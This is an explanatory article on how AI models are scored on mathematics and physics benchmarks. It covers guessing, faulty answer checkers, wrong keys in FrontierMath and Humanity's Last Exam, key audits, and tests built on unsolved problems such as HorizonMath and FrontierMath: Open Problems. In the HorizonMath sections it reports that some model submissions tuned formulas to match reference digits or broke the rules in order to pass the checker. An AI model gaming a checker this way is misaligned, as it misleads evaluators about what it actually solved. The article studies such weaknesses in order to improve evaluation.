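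Lucky guesses can't explain most of the 57%. GPT-5 had solved 130 problems after 16 runs and 134 after 32. If each of the 160 problems still unsolved after 16 runs had a 1% chance of being guessed per run, the next 16 runs would have added about 24. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each. At that rate, about ten of those 1,000 attempts should have succeeded, but none did.

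The second check can miss easily guessed problems, because models would probably have solved them earlier, which would exclude them from the ten. Luck may explain some of the 25 problems that only one of Epoch AI's six groups of runs had solved. But ChatGPT Agent accounts for 14 of these, and web search, which no other model had, is a more plausible explanation for those. Agreement between models doesn't rule out a shared shortcut either, as the snail problem shows.

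A low success rate can also come from real but unreliable ability. Epoch AI imagines a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. In a somewhat similar real case, Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on a hard AIME problem 100 times, and it was right twice. Random guesses from 0 to 999 would do that well only about one time in 200, so Grok 4 probably did more than guess.

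With enough attempts, the any-success score becomes a poor measure of reasoning on problems with short answers. In the study by Mang and colleagues, the small model made 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. It found the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but gave sound reasoning with it on only 27%. Random guesses from 0 to 999 would be expected to score 64% with the same number of attempts.

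### Making guesses pay less

The simplest remedy is to require a model to answer correctly more than once. With g = 1%, the chance of guessing correctly at least twice in five independent attempts is about 0.1%. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) treats ten correct answers out of ten as a reasonable standard for multiple-choice questions.

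Requiring a model to answer correctly in a minimum share of its attempts can change which model looks better. When Stump and colleagues had models attempt each of the 100 Leipzig questions 20 times, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 at least once and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40. But Gemini solved 20 questions in at least half of its attempts, while Claude solved 16. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) explains the discrepancy by showing that a score that counts any success is a weighted average over levels of reliability, with most of the weight on the low levels. For eight attempts, 90% of the weight falls on success rates below 25%.

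On CritPt, Zhu and colleagues report a stricter rate that counts only consistently solved challenges. Under this rule, GPT-5 with code and web search fell from an average of 12.6% to 10.0%, and o3 fell from 1.4% to zero. Such a rule also excludes some real ability that isn't yet reliable. It multiplies the computing needed and doesn't exclude answers reached by a shortcut that works every time.

Requiring several correct answers for credit on an item helps when each answer alone is easy to guess. With seven unrelated yes-or-no questions, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 128 chance of earning credit. But a solver who understands the problem and gets each question right 95% of the time would earn credit only about 70% of the time.

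Another option is to change the numbers in the problem for each run, so that a memorised answer no longer works. This doesn't stop a solver who has extrapolated a correct formula, and it doesn't help with the snail problem, where the answer is still 3 on a board of a different size. The author also needs a reliable way to compute the correct answer each time.

Penalties for wrong answers reduce the incentive to guess. FrontierMath gives zero both for a wrong answer and for no answer, so a guess can't lower the score. Its prompt requires a model that has used 660,000 tokens to submit an answer in its next message, even if it hasn't finished. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, submitting would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 20% chance of being right.

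Penalizing wrong answers could change scores substantially. In the Leipzig runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 42% of the time but was right in about half of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 answered 65% of the time and was right in less than a quarter. With a quarter-point penalty for each wrong answer, Gemini's 406 correct runs would be worth about 300 points and Claude's 294 only about 41. This comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, since neither model was told of a penalty and some of Gemini's blanks may be technical failures rather than caution. A penalty also makes the score depend on a different skill, judging when an answer is likely to be wrong.

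### Guessing as a research skill

Some mathematicians would object that making answers hard to guess penalises a valuable skill, because mathematicians rarely discover theorems by deduction from axioms; they guess from intuition and experience, and justify the guess afterwards. In the 1790s the teenage Gauss looked at tables of primes and saw that the number of primes up to x is roughly x/log x. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer found their conjecture about elliptic curves in the early 1960s by plotting computer data, and it is still open. Models sometimes work in a similar way. The mathematician Dan Romik, whom Epoch AI hired to try out Deep Think, saw it solve one of his research-style problems by recognising which known techniques were relevant and applying them heuristically.

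The objection is right about research, but a score that mixes guessing with derivation is still hard to interpret. Mathematicians needed complex analysis to prove what Gauss had guessed, and didn't manage it until 1896, but checking an answer against a key doesn't show whether the solver guessed it or proved it. An evaluator who wants to measure guessing can do so openly, by supplying data, asking for a general rule and testing that rule on cases the solver hasn't seen. The stack-sorting formula that Deep Think extrapolated would deserve full marks on such a test, but very few on a test of deriving the formula.

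## Comparing submissions with the key, and finding wrong keys

A model that derives the right answer can still lose the point, because the checker may fail to recognise it or the key may be wrong. For strong models, these faults can far outnumber the models' own mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to explain 308 apparent errors on six physics tests, and the physicists attributed only 19 to the model.

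### Submitting an answer as a program

Under Epoch AI's protocol for FrontierMath, the model receives a problem and the type of its answer, often an integer or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. While it works, it can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It then submits a function named "answer" that takes no input, prints nothing and returns an object of the stated type. Epoch AI runs the function, with a 30-second limit, and compares the returned object with the key.

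A model that submits its answer as a function can return 3¹⁵⁰ − 2⁹⁰ without copying out 72 digits, and the checker doesn't have to search a page of prose for the answer. Tests that take answers in prose can reject correct ones because of their format. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, Epoch AI gives no credit unless the model writes "Answer:" followed by a letter. Three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often ignored the format.

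Stating the type makes it clear whether to return a fraction or a decimal. It also provides a small hint, since a solver who knows that the answer is an integer can round a numerical estimate to the nearest one. The time limit prevents the function from running a long search. A model that needs one has to split it into 30-second runs beforehand and keep track of the results itself, because Python's memory is cleared between runs.

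Some submissions never reach the checker. When Gemini 3 Pro attempted Tier 4, the connection to Google's servers kept failing on three of the 48 problems. Epoch AI retried at least ten times, then marked the three problems wrong. The model scored 19% and could have reached 25% by solving those three.

### Deciding whether two answers are equal

Integers are the easiest answers to compare, because Python can store every digit of them. The main source of error is ordinary division, which in Python returns a decimal with only about 16 reliable digits, so a model that uses it to compute a seventy-digit answer will get most of the digits wrong.

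Expressions are harder to compare. Suppose the key is √2 + √3 and a model submits √(5 + 2√6). Squaring both confirms that they are equal. But SymPy's equality operator tests whether two expressions have the same structure, and these don't, so a checker that relies on it will reject a correct answer. A better checker subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero, though this can also fail. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether two expressions are equal for all expressions built from a short list of familiar functions, including the sine, the exponential and the absolute value.

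Many checkers therefore calculate both answers as decimals and accept a submission that is close enough. Python's standard function for this allows a difference of one part in a billion by default. If the answer is a count of 400,000,000,007 objects, the function accepts any number within 400 of that, so a solver who overlooked one case and submitted 400,000,000,006 would be marked correct.

Integers need no tolerance, and the checker can compare other numbers to more digits. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is not an integer, but it differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. Fifty digits are enough to tell the two apart, and a computer can calculate them almost instantly. The tolerance must also suit the size of the answer. A fixed margin of one millionth would accept zero as the value of Planck's constant, which is about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ in standard units.

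When an answer has several parts, the right way to compare it with the key depends on whether their order matters. If a question asks for the roots of an equation, a model should not lose the point for listing 3 before 2. Comparing the answers as sets solves this, but sets ignore repeats. If the roots are 1, 1 and 2 and the question asks for repeated roots to be listed each time they occur, a set comparison will wrongly accept 1 and 2. Sorting both lists before comparing them allows any order and still counts repeats. Other answers have too many correct forms to list. The points of a graph can have any labels, for instance, so the checker has to test whether some relabelling turns the submitted graph into the one in the key.

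### Fixed rules and model graders

A problem on PHYBench, one of the six physics tests, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The key was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. PHYBench's checker scores an expression by how much editing it would need to match the key, and it gave this answer a zero.

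Instead of fixed rules, a test can use a model grader to check whether the submission matches the key. This is a much narrower task than judging a proof. On four of the tests, Ansari and colleagues had physicists review every question that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Test | Marked by | Failed questions | Faulty question or key | Checker's error | Model's error |
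|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Fixed rules | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Fixed rules | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules with help from a model grader | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | Model grader | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The checker was at fault in 88 of the 130 failures on the two tests with fixed rules, and in 7 of the 120 failures on the two with a model grader. These figures don't give the rate at which each checker rejects correct work, because they are shares of the failures rather than of all correct answers. They also don't measure false acceptances, because the physicists didn't review the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed.

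Fixed rules can also change which model appears to be best, since models tend to write formulas in different forms. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led with 46.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions and switched to a model grader, all three scored between 87% and 91%, and GPT-5.6 Sol was narrowly first.

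Model graders also make mistakes. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, two people read 400 conversations and judged whether the model's final answer meant the same as the reference answer. The best single model grader matched the human verdict 92.5% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven graders matched it 96.0% of the time. The eleven graders were unanimous in just over a quarter of conversations, and in those they matched the human verdict 99.1% of the time. Graders may do better in mathematics, because comparing two formulas is probably easier than finding the final answer in a long conversation.

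An error rate of 7.5% would still matter a great deal on a very hard or very easy test. If a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of right ones, a model whose true score is *s* will receive

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

If a grader accepts 7.5% of wrong answers and rejects 7.5% of right ones, a model that truly scores 2% would appear to score about 9%, with four fifths of its credit coming from wrong answers, while one that truly scores 98% would appear to score 91%. One sensible compromise is to accept exact matches by rule, send everything else to two model graders, and have a person read the cases where they disagree.

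### The FrontierMath correction

None of this helps if the key is wrong. In its October 2025 analysis of repeated runs, Epoch AI allowed for errors in about 10% of FrontierMath's problems, and for some months it found only scattered faults. In January 2026, it fixed two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty checker, so Epoch AI marked the stored submissions again and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other had a mistake in its wording, so the old submissions answered a different question and could not be reused. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

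Epoch AI also corrected the wording of one of the public sample problems. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as printed but not for the one its author intended.

A much larger correction followed. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. It published version 2 on 12 June, with 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

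Mantell and Stewart call the errors "small but critical". Neither their newsletter nor the benchmark's change log sorts them by type, so it isn't clear how many were wrong keys rather than badly worded problems or faulty checkers.

Errors on this scale make the old scores hard to interpret. If no model could get credit for any of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, a perfect model would have scored only about 57% on the old version, and the 50% that Epoch AI reported for GPT-5.4 Pro would have been close to the maximum. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version. On that assumption, a model that solves 87% of the sound problems would have scored about 50% on the old one. The assumption is probably too strong, since a model can sometimes work out the intended meaning of a badly worded problem, or make the same mistake as its author. Still, much of the difference between 50% and 87% could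 come from the correction.

All models scored higher in version 2, but Mantell and Stewart report that the ranking stayed similar. This makes sense if most of the faulty problems had lowered every strong model's score by about the same amount.

### Error rates in other expert-written tests

FrontierMath's error rate isn't unusual for a test this difficult. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites this estimate, revises the whole exam and puts questions still in dispute in a separate set. In the physics part, Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of 202 questions, or 43%, without reviewing the ones that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed. They also found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory written by specialists,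 and in 21 of the 56 challenges they reviewed from CritPt, Zhu and colleagues' physics benchmark.

Many of these faults are missing assumptions rather than wrong answers. In one CritPt challenge, the task is to find the lowest energy of a small grid of quantum spins, but the problem doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use for the spin operators. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert might guess which one the author meant, but the question as written doesn't have a unique answer.

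CritPt also shows how hard it can be to locate a fault when the keys are secret. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 32.3% on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues couldn't obtain the official keys, so their physicists derived new ones, and the model scored 82.6% on 56 of the challenges before anyone changed the wording. The missing 14 challenges can't explain the difference, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed all of them. Something in the official keys, the marking or the running of the test must account for most of the gap. For example, Ansari and colleagues gave the model tools, which may have helped it. Repairing the wording then added only about five points.

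### When a disagreement counts against the key

An evaluator normally treats a mismatch with the key as the model's mistake, but this becomes less reasonable as models improve. Suppose a share *w* of the keys are wrong, and a model solves a share *m* of the items whose keys are right. Assume also that the model never matches a wrong key by accident. When the model and the key disagree, the chance that the key is wrong is

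w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − m)).

If 10% of the keys are wrong and the model can solve only 2% of the sound items, the chance that the key is wrong when the model disagrees with it is about 10%, so a disagreement is almost no evidence against the key. The chance rises to 18% for a model that solves half the sound items, 53% for one that solves 90%, and 85% for one that solves 98%. The answers of a model that solves 98% are more reliable than the author's, so the evaluator should check the key first.

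Evidence from easier tests is consistent with this. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to twelve models from three companies. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these with the help of an earlier expert review. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

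However, unanimous disagreement with the key finds only some of the errors. The earlier review had corrected 85 keys among these questions, but all twelve models had given answers that differed from the original key in only 34 of those cases. An evaluator who waited for unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 60%.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the questions are harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions for which all eight candidate answers were the same. On three tests, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On the much harder MedXpertQA, 79% were. Some of those keys may be wrong, but probably too few to make unanimous answers reliable on that test.

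Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model that agrees with the first is much weaker evidence than a second independent opinion. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, against 26 to 27% when the study randomly shuffled which answers went with which questions. Agreement among repeated attempts by one model is weaker evidence still. One HLE-Physics question asks for the sum of three numbers (48, 16 and 128). In each of four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found all three numbers but added their reciprocals.

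### Auditing the key

Disagreement can help an evaluator choose which questions to check, but someone still has to decide which answer is right. *From Small to Large* (2026), which tests twelve models on medical questions, describes an audit with several useful precautions. It covered 107 questions that every model had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those that every model had solved. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received them in shuffled order without knowing which group a question came from or what any model had answered. It answered each question itself before rating the key. A flag against a key stood only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, also rejected it.

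Of 136 flags, 125 were upheld. They covered 61% of the questions that every model had missed, 13% of those on which the leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 that every model had solved. Only 22 of the 125 questions had plainly wrong keys. Another 63 were ambiguous or flawed, 37 had an equally good second answer, and three had outdated keys. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

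This audit's weakness is that the auditor was also a model, so it may share the mistakes of the models whose answers prompted the review. Telling a second model to argue the other side may not help much. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved documents with evidence against the unanimous answer worked better, overturning 14 to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3 to 5.5% of the right ones. A reviewer therefore needs new evidence, such as a reference work or a separate calculation.

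To adapt the procedure to a mathematics test, an evaluator could have models from different developers, and where possible a human expert, solve each item without seeing the key. If they agree on an answer that differs from the key, or don't agree with one another, the item goes to a specialist. The specialist compares their solutions with the author's written solution and looks for the step where they diverge. This is much easier if authors had to write full solutions, as Stump and colleagues required for the Leipzig questions. The evaluator should change the key only when the specialist can point to the mistake. A majority vote among models is not enough, because if the majority were wrong, the new key would reward later models for making the same error.

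### How a partial audit inflates scores

Reviewing only the items that a strong model fails saves expensive expert time, but it biases the corrected score upwards. Suppose 20 items in a test of 100 have two equally natural readings, and a model solves 60 of the 80 clear ones. It can solve either reading of the other 20 but picks the author's reading half the time, so it scores 70%. If the evaluator reviews the 30 failures and drops the ten ambiguous items among them, the score becomes 70 out of 90, or 78%. Reviewing all 100 items would remove all 20 ambiguous ones and give a score of 60 out of 80, or 75%.

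The HLE-Physics audit by Ansari and colleagues has this weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116, but its number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The whole increase therefore comes from removing 86 questions that the model had failed in an earlier set of runs. Removing them was right if they really were faulty, but nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model had passed at least once, and some of those may be just as faulty. The selection may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol over other models. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0, although a difference that small could be chance.

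The bias doesn't explain most of what Ansari and colleagues found. On CMT-Benchmark, they reviewed every question regardless of how the model had scored on it, repaired 29 and removed only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

An evaluator who can't review everything can estimate the bias by also reviewing a random sample of the items that models passed, as *From Small to Large* did. None of the 60 items in its sample were flagged, which suggests that faults are rare among questions that every model solves, though the result doesn't rule out a rate of up to about 5%.

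Models also need to be rerun on corrected items, ideally every model on the leaderboard. In January 2026, models that had scored 10% or less on Tier 4 were not rerun on the reworded problem, which was worth about two points. *every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends small, frequent updates that fix only the faulty items, so that evaluators need to rerun models only on those. Stewart reports in the October 2026 *Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews that month, a service that audits AI benchmarks and publishes information about their quality.

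## Testing on unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check

An unsolved problem has no known answer for a model to have memorised and no answer key that could be wrong. Without a key, the evaluator can still mark answers if a solution would be a definite object or formula that a program can test.

### Objects, records and formulas

In the simplest kind of problem, the task is to find an object with certain properties. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Until August 2026, nobody had found one with 668 rows. A program can check a candidate in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Trying every possible table is hopeless because there are 2^446,224 of them.

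Other problems ask the solver to beat a published record. In one, the solver can slide each of 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes up or down, and the aim is to overlap them so that together they cover as little area as possible. The program calculates the area and accepts anything below the record, which stood at about 0.11481. It can't determine whether an even smaller area is possible, but checking that an answer beats the record doesn't require this.

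A problem can also ask for an exact formula for a number known only numerically. For example, one integral from physics is about 1.774. A computer can calculate it to hundreds of digits, but the paper it came from gave no formula for it. The checking program evaluates the solver's formula and compares the two numbers digit by digit. A match is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but it doesn't prove it.

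### HorizonMath

The triangles and the integral both come from HorizonMath, a public benchmark. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 113 problems, up from 101 in an earlier one. AI agents searched the research literature for candidate problems and experts narrowed down the list, which cost much less than asking mathematicians to write new problems. Ten of the 113 have known solutions and serve as a control, because a model that fails all ten probably isn't ready for the rest.

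Most of the problems ask for a formula, which may use fractions, roots, constants such as π and e, and standard functions from a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. It may not contain an integral, an infinite series, a numerical search for a root or a long decimal typed in by hand. Without these rules, a model could submit a program that calculates the integral numerically, which would match every digit without adding any new knowledge.

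The checker compares the formula with the reference value to 20 digits, or fewer if the reference isn't known that precisely. Comparing digits doesn't show whether a submission follows the rules, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reads each submission and rejects any that break the rules. It also rejects formulas that look tuned to match the reference value. One such formula included the fractions 11/146 and 1/1,813,961 for no apparent reason.

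GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, solved 13 problems (11.5%), while every other model scored under 10%. Seven of its 13 were control problems, so it solved only 6 of the 103 unsolved ones. No model outside OpenAI solved any of those. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the best current models would probably score higher.

These scores depend heavily on the screening. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, 10 of its answers were accepted and another 50 matched numerically but broke the rules. If all 60 had counted, its score would have been 53% instead of 9%. Wang and colleagues call the screening extremely robust but acknowledge that it may reject valid formulas that use unusual constructions. Experts confirmed all six new results that passed the screening or the other checks, but reviewing accepted answers can't show how often valid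 ones are rejected.

Four of the six new results are formulas, including one for the physics integral, and the other two beat published records. None is an object of the Hadamard kind, where a solver that fails to find an example has no partial result to report. GPT-5.4 Pro found three of the six. GPT-5.6 Sol found those and the other three, which are all formulas.

### When a wrong formula matches 20 digits

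Suppose a program tries a trillion (10¹²) unrelated formulas against a 20-digit value. Each has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching by accident, so the expected number of false matches is 10⁻⁸, or about one in every 100 million such searches.

The danger is much greater when a formula has adjustable parts. For example, a formula might multiply each of five constants, such as π, √2, ln 2, ζ(3) and Catalan's constant, by a whole number between −10,000 and 10,000, add the results, and divide the total by a whole number up to 10,000. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to do this, far more than the 10²⁰ possible strings of 20 digits. Many of the results are nowhere near the target, but on a rough count at least tens of thousands of them should match any value of ordinary size to 20 digits by coincidence.

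A solver doesn't have to try them all, either, because standard algorithms such as PSLQ take a list of decimals and quickly find whole-number combinations that fit. So the number of matching digits means little except in comparison with the number of digits the solver was free to choose. In this example, the solver chose six whole numbers of about four digits each, or about 24 digits in total, which is more than enough to fit 20.

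The formula that GPT-5.4 Pro found for the physics integral is in no such danger:

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula contains only small numbers and agrees with the integral to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

This is why HorizonMath shows solvers at most five significant digits of the target. A solver can tune a formula to fit those five, but the formula will pass only if the next 15 also match by chance, and the odds of that are about 1 in 10¹⁵. Showing a few digits is still useful because mathematicians often test an idea against a rough numerical value. On one of the control problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro derived the formula ln 3/(24π²), calculated that it was about 0.004638, and found that this matched the value in the prompt.

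One rejected submission is an example of tuning a formula to match only a few digits. The task was to find a formula for the four-dimensional Watson integral, a number that comes up in the study of random walks. The model took the value of a known function and added π/104. The result is about 0.30986672, while the true value is about 0.30986678, so it would pass a five-digit test but fail a 20-digit one. The paper lists this among submissions that passed an initial numerical screen, so that screen must have been looser than the 20-digit rule. Some of the 50 rejected answers from Codex may therefore have been similar near misses.

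Hiding digits offers less protection against a solver that can run code. The problem usually defines the number, so the solver can calculate more digits itself and fit a formula to them. HorizonMath's reference calculations are also public. A better defence would be to compare more digits wherever the reference value allows it. A formula tuned to match 100 digits needs roughly 100 digits' worth of adjustable numbers, so a simple limit on formula length would catch it without a language model having to judge it.

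### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began as a pilot with 14 problems in January 2026 and grew to 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviews how interesting each one is. Epoch AI sorts them into four levels:

- A *moderately interesting* problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
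- A *solid result* would be typical work for a strong researcher in the area.
- A *major advance* would get the attention of people across a broad field such as number theory.
- A *breakthrough* would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

Contributors to the pilot also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time to have an even chance of solving a problem. The shortest answer was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, though Epoch AI reports that many contributors considered these guesses little better than noise.

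Each problem has its own checker. Some only test whether whole numbers satisfy an equation, while others rely on specialised mathematical software. Epoch AI tests the checkers on easier variants with known solutions. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* describes one problem, which is to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, and its easier variant, which uses the smaller group M22.

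A model gets four runs at each problem and can use Python, a command line and web search in each run. Epoch AI retires a problem once someone has solved it, because later models could look up the solution. The benchmark therefore gives no percentage score for comparing models. It can still show which kinds of problem AI has solved from a list that people chose beforehand. Epoch AI calls this list a "denominator" for AI's contributions, because people can't tell from news of a famous result how many similar problems the models failed on.

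Five of the problems that have since been solved show how varied the outcomes are:

| Problem | What the checker looks for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey-style hypergraphs | A program that builds larger examples than the known recipe | GPT-5.4 Pro solved it in March 2026 |
| Mathieu group M23 | A polynomial of degree 23 with the required symmetries | Six mathematicians found one with AI's help |
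| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | A table of +1s and −1s with the required rows | Three people and Claude found one in August 2026 |
| Elliptic curves of large rank | A curve of rank at least 30, one more than the record | Claude and two people found one in August 2026 |
| Fair committees | An election in which no committee is fair | Three researchers and GPT-6 Astra proved that there isn't one |

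The hypergraph problem was the first that AI solved. It comes from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. A hypergraph is a collection of sets of points. The task is to build one with as many points as possible, where every point is in at least one set and no choice of sets leaves more than n points in exactly one of the chosen sets. For n = 15, the known recipe gives 43 points. The solver must write a program that beats the recipe by a constant factor from n = 15 onwards.

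Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian, who confirmed it, had wondered about the same approach but thought it would be hard to work out. Epoch AI later gave other models four attempts each at the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a standard version of GPT-5.4 each solved it twice, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and three earlier models never solved it.

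A checker can only run such a program for particular values of n, but the improvement has to hold for every large n, and showing that requires a proof. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote up its solution, but Epoch AI didn't test whether the other three models could prove that their solutions worked in general.

In July, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark because it no longer considered the problem notable enough. It said this judgment did not depend on the AI's solution. The removal is still awkward, because the benchmark rates problems in advance partly to prevent people from playing down results afterwards.

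### Deciding who solved it

Checking that an answer is correct doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. In *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, Huang, Jackson and colleagues give an explicit polynomial for M23, the last of the 26 "sporadic" simple groups for which nobody had one. Epoch AI initially credited the result to humans. One of the mathematicians had said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, and another had said that people made some of the most important decisions.

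The day after that ruling, Epoch AI provisionally credited the Hadamard matrix to AI, although three people had worked on it with Claude. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced the matrix on X, along with others that filled every remaining gap up to order 2,000. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that some colleagues were annoyed by this "one-tweet mathematics", in which the post more or less is the mathematical object. Readers can check the matrix from such a post but learn very little about how anyone found it. Nechita guesses that finding it took new ideas, a strong model and a lot of computing.

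In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone, and relabelled several earlier solutions. The label depends largely on what the people involved report, which is much weaker evidence than a program's check of the solution.

### Problems that may have no solution

The program can confirm that a suitable object exists when a model submits one, but a lack of submissions doesn't show whether the model failed to find an object or none exists.

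The committee problem, for example, asked for an election in which every possible committee is unfair. Suppose eight voters choose two people from four candidates. Five approve of candidates 3 and 4, and the other three approve of 1 and 2. Electing 1 and 2 would be unfair, because five of eight voters are enough to deserve one of the two seats and they would get neither. A committee is fair if no group of voters has such a complaint.

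No such election exists. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* reports that Becker, Greger and Peters proved this with GPT-6 Astra, and that they attribute the main idea and the proof to the model. Epoch AI rated the result a "major advance", but the checker could not have accepted it because it could only accept a counterexample. Epoch AI still marked the problem as solved, since its policy allows for proofs that a problem has no solution. Other mathematicians judge those proofs.

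Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable as stated, because the object either doesn't exist or is too large for the checker to handle. In September, Epoch AI dropped a problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

The share of impossible problems among those left also rises over time, because solvers remove the possible ones. If 15 of the 50 are impossible, they make up 30% at the start and half of what remains once 20 of the others are solved. A lull in new solutions could therefore mean that AI has stopped improving on such problems, or that few solvable ones are left. Litt points out that nobody will know when the benchmark is saturated.

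In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems after deciding that their checkers weren't good enough at recognising correct solutions. One asked for a surface with many singular points. The other, a "breakthrough" in the pilot, asked for a method of deciding whether a single crossing change is enough to untie a given knot. Such a method would be difficult to mark because a correct one might be too slow to finish on the test knots, and a wrong one might happen to give the right yes-or-no answers on all of them.

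### Records that fall to computing power

When nobody has put much effort into a record, breaking it may take little new mathematics. The area problem with 128 triangles is an example. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, set the old record in 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro lowered it by 4.9%, to about 0.10915. It submitted a program that starts from a few sensible arrangements, then shifts groups of triangles up or down and keeps each change that reduces the area. Choosing the starting arrangements and groups took some skill, but most of the work was optimisation, and HorizonMath is supposed to exclude problems that standard numerical optimisation can solve.

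Epoch AI tries to limit this by choosing records that people have made a serious effort to break. It marks a problem as solved the first time the record falls and doesn't count later improvements, because the new record will have had much less attention. The elliptic curve problem suggests that this policy is sensible. A curve's rank is the largest number of independent rational points on it. According to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on 20 August 2026, and the same team produced one of rank at least 31 three days later. Counting these as separate discoveries would probably exaggerate how much new mathematics they involved.

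Listing 30 independent points proves that the rank is at least 30, and a program can check the list. Showing that there is no 31st independent point is much harder, and for this curve mathematicians can do it only by assuming conjectures such as Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer.

The checker accepts a correct object however it was found. Before any of the problems had been solved, Epoch AI warned that a company might solve one by running a supercomputer search for a month, with less insight than anyone expected. Litt similarly writes in Epoch AI's editorial commentary that, with many of these problems, people can judge only afterwards whether a model did something new or just scaled up existing ideas.

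### Disproofs count, proofs don't

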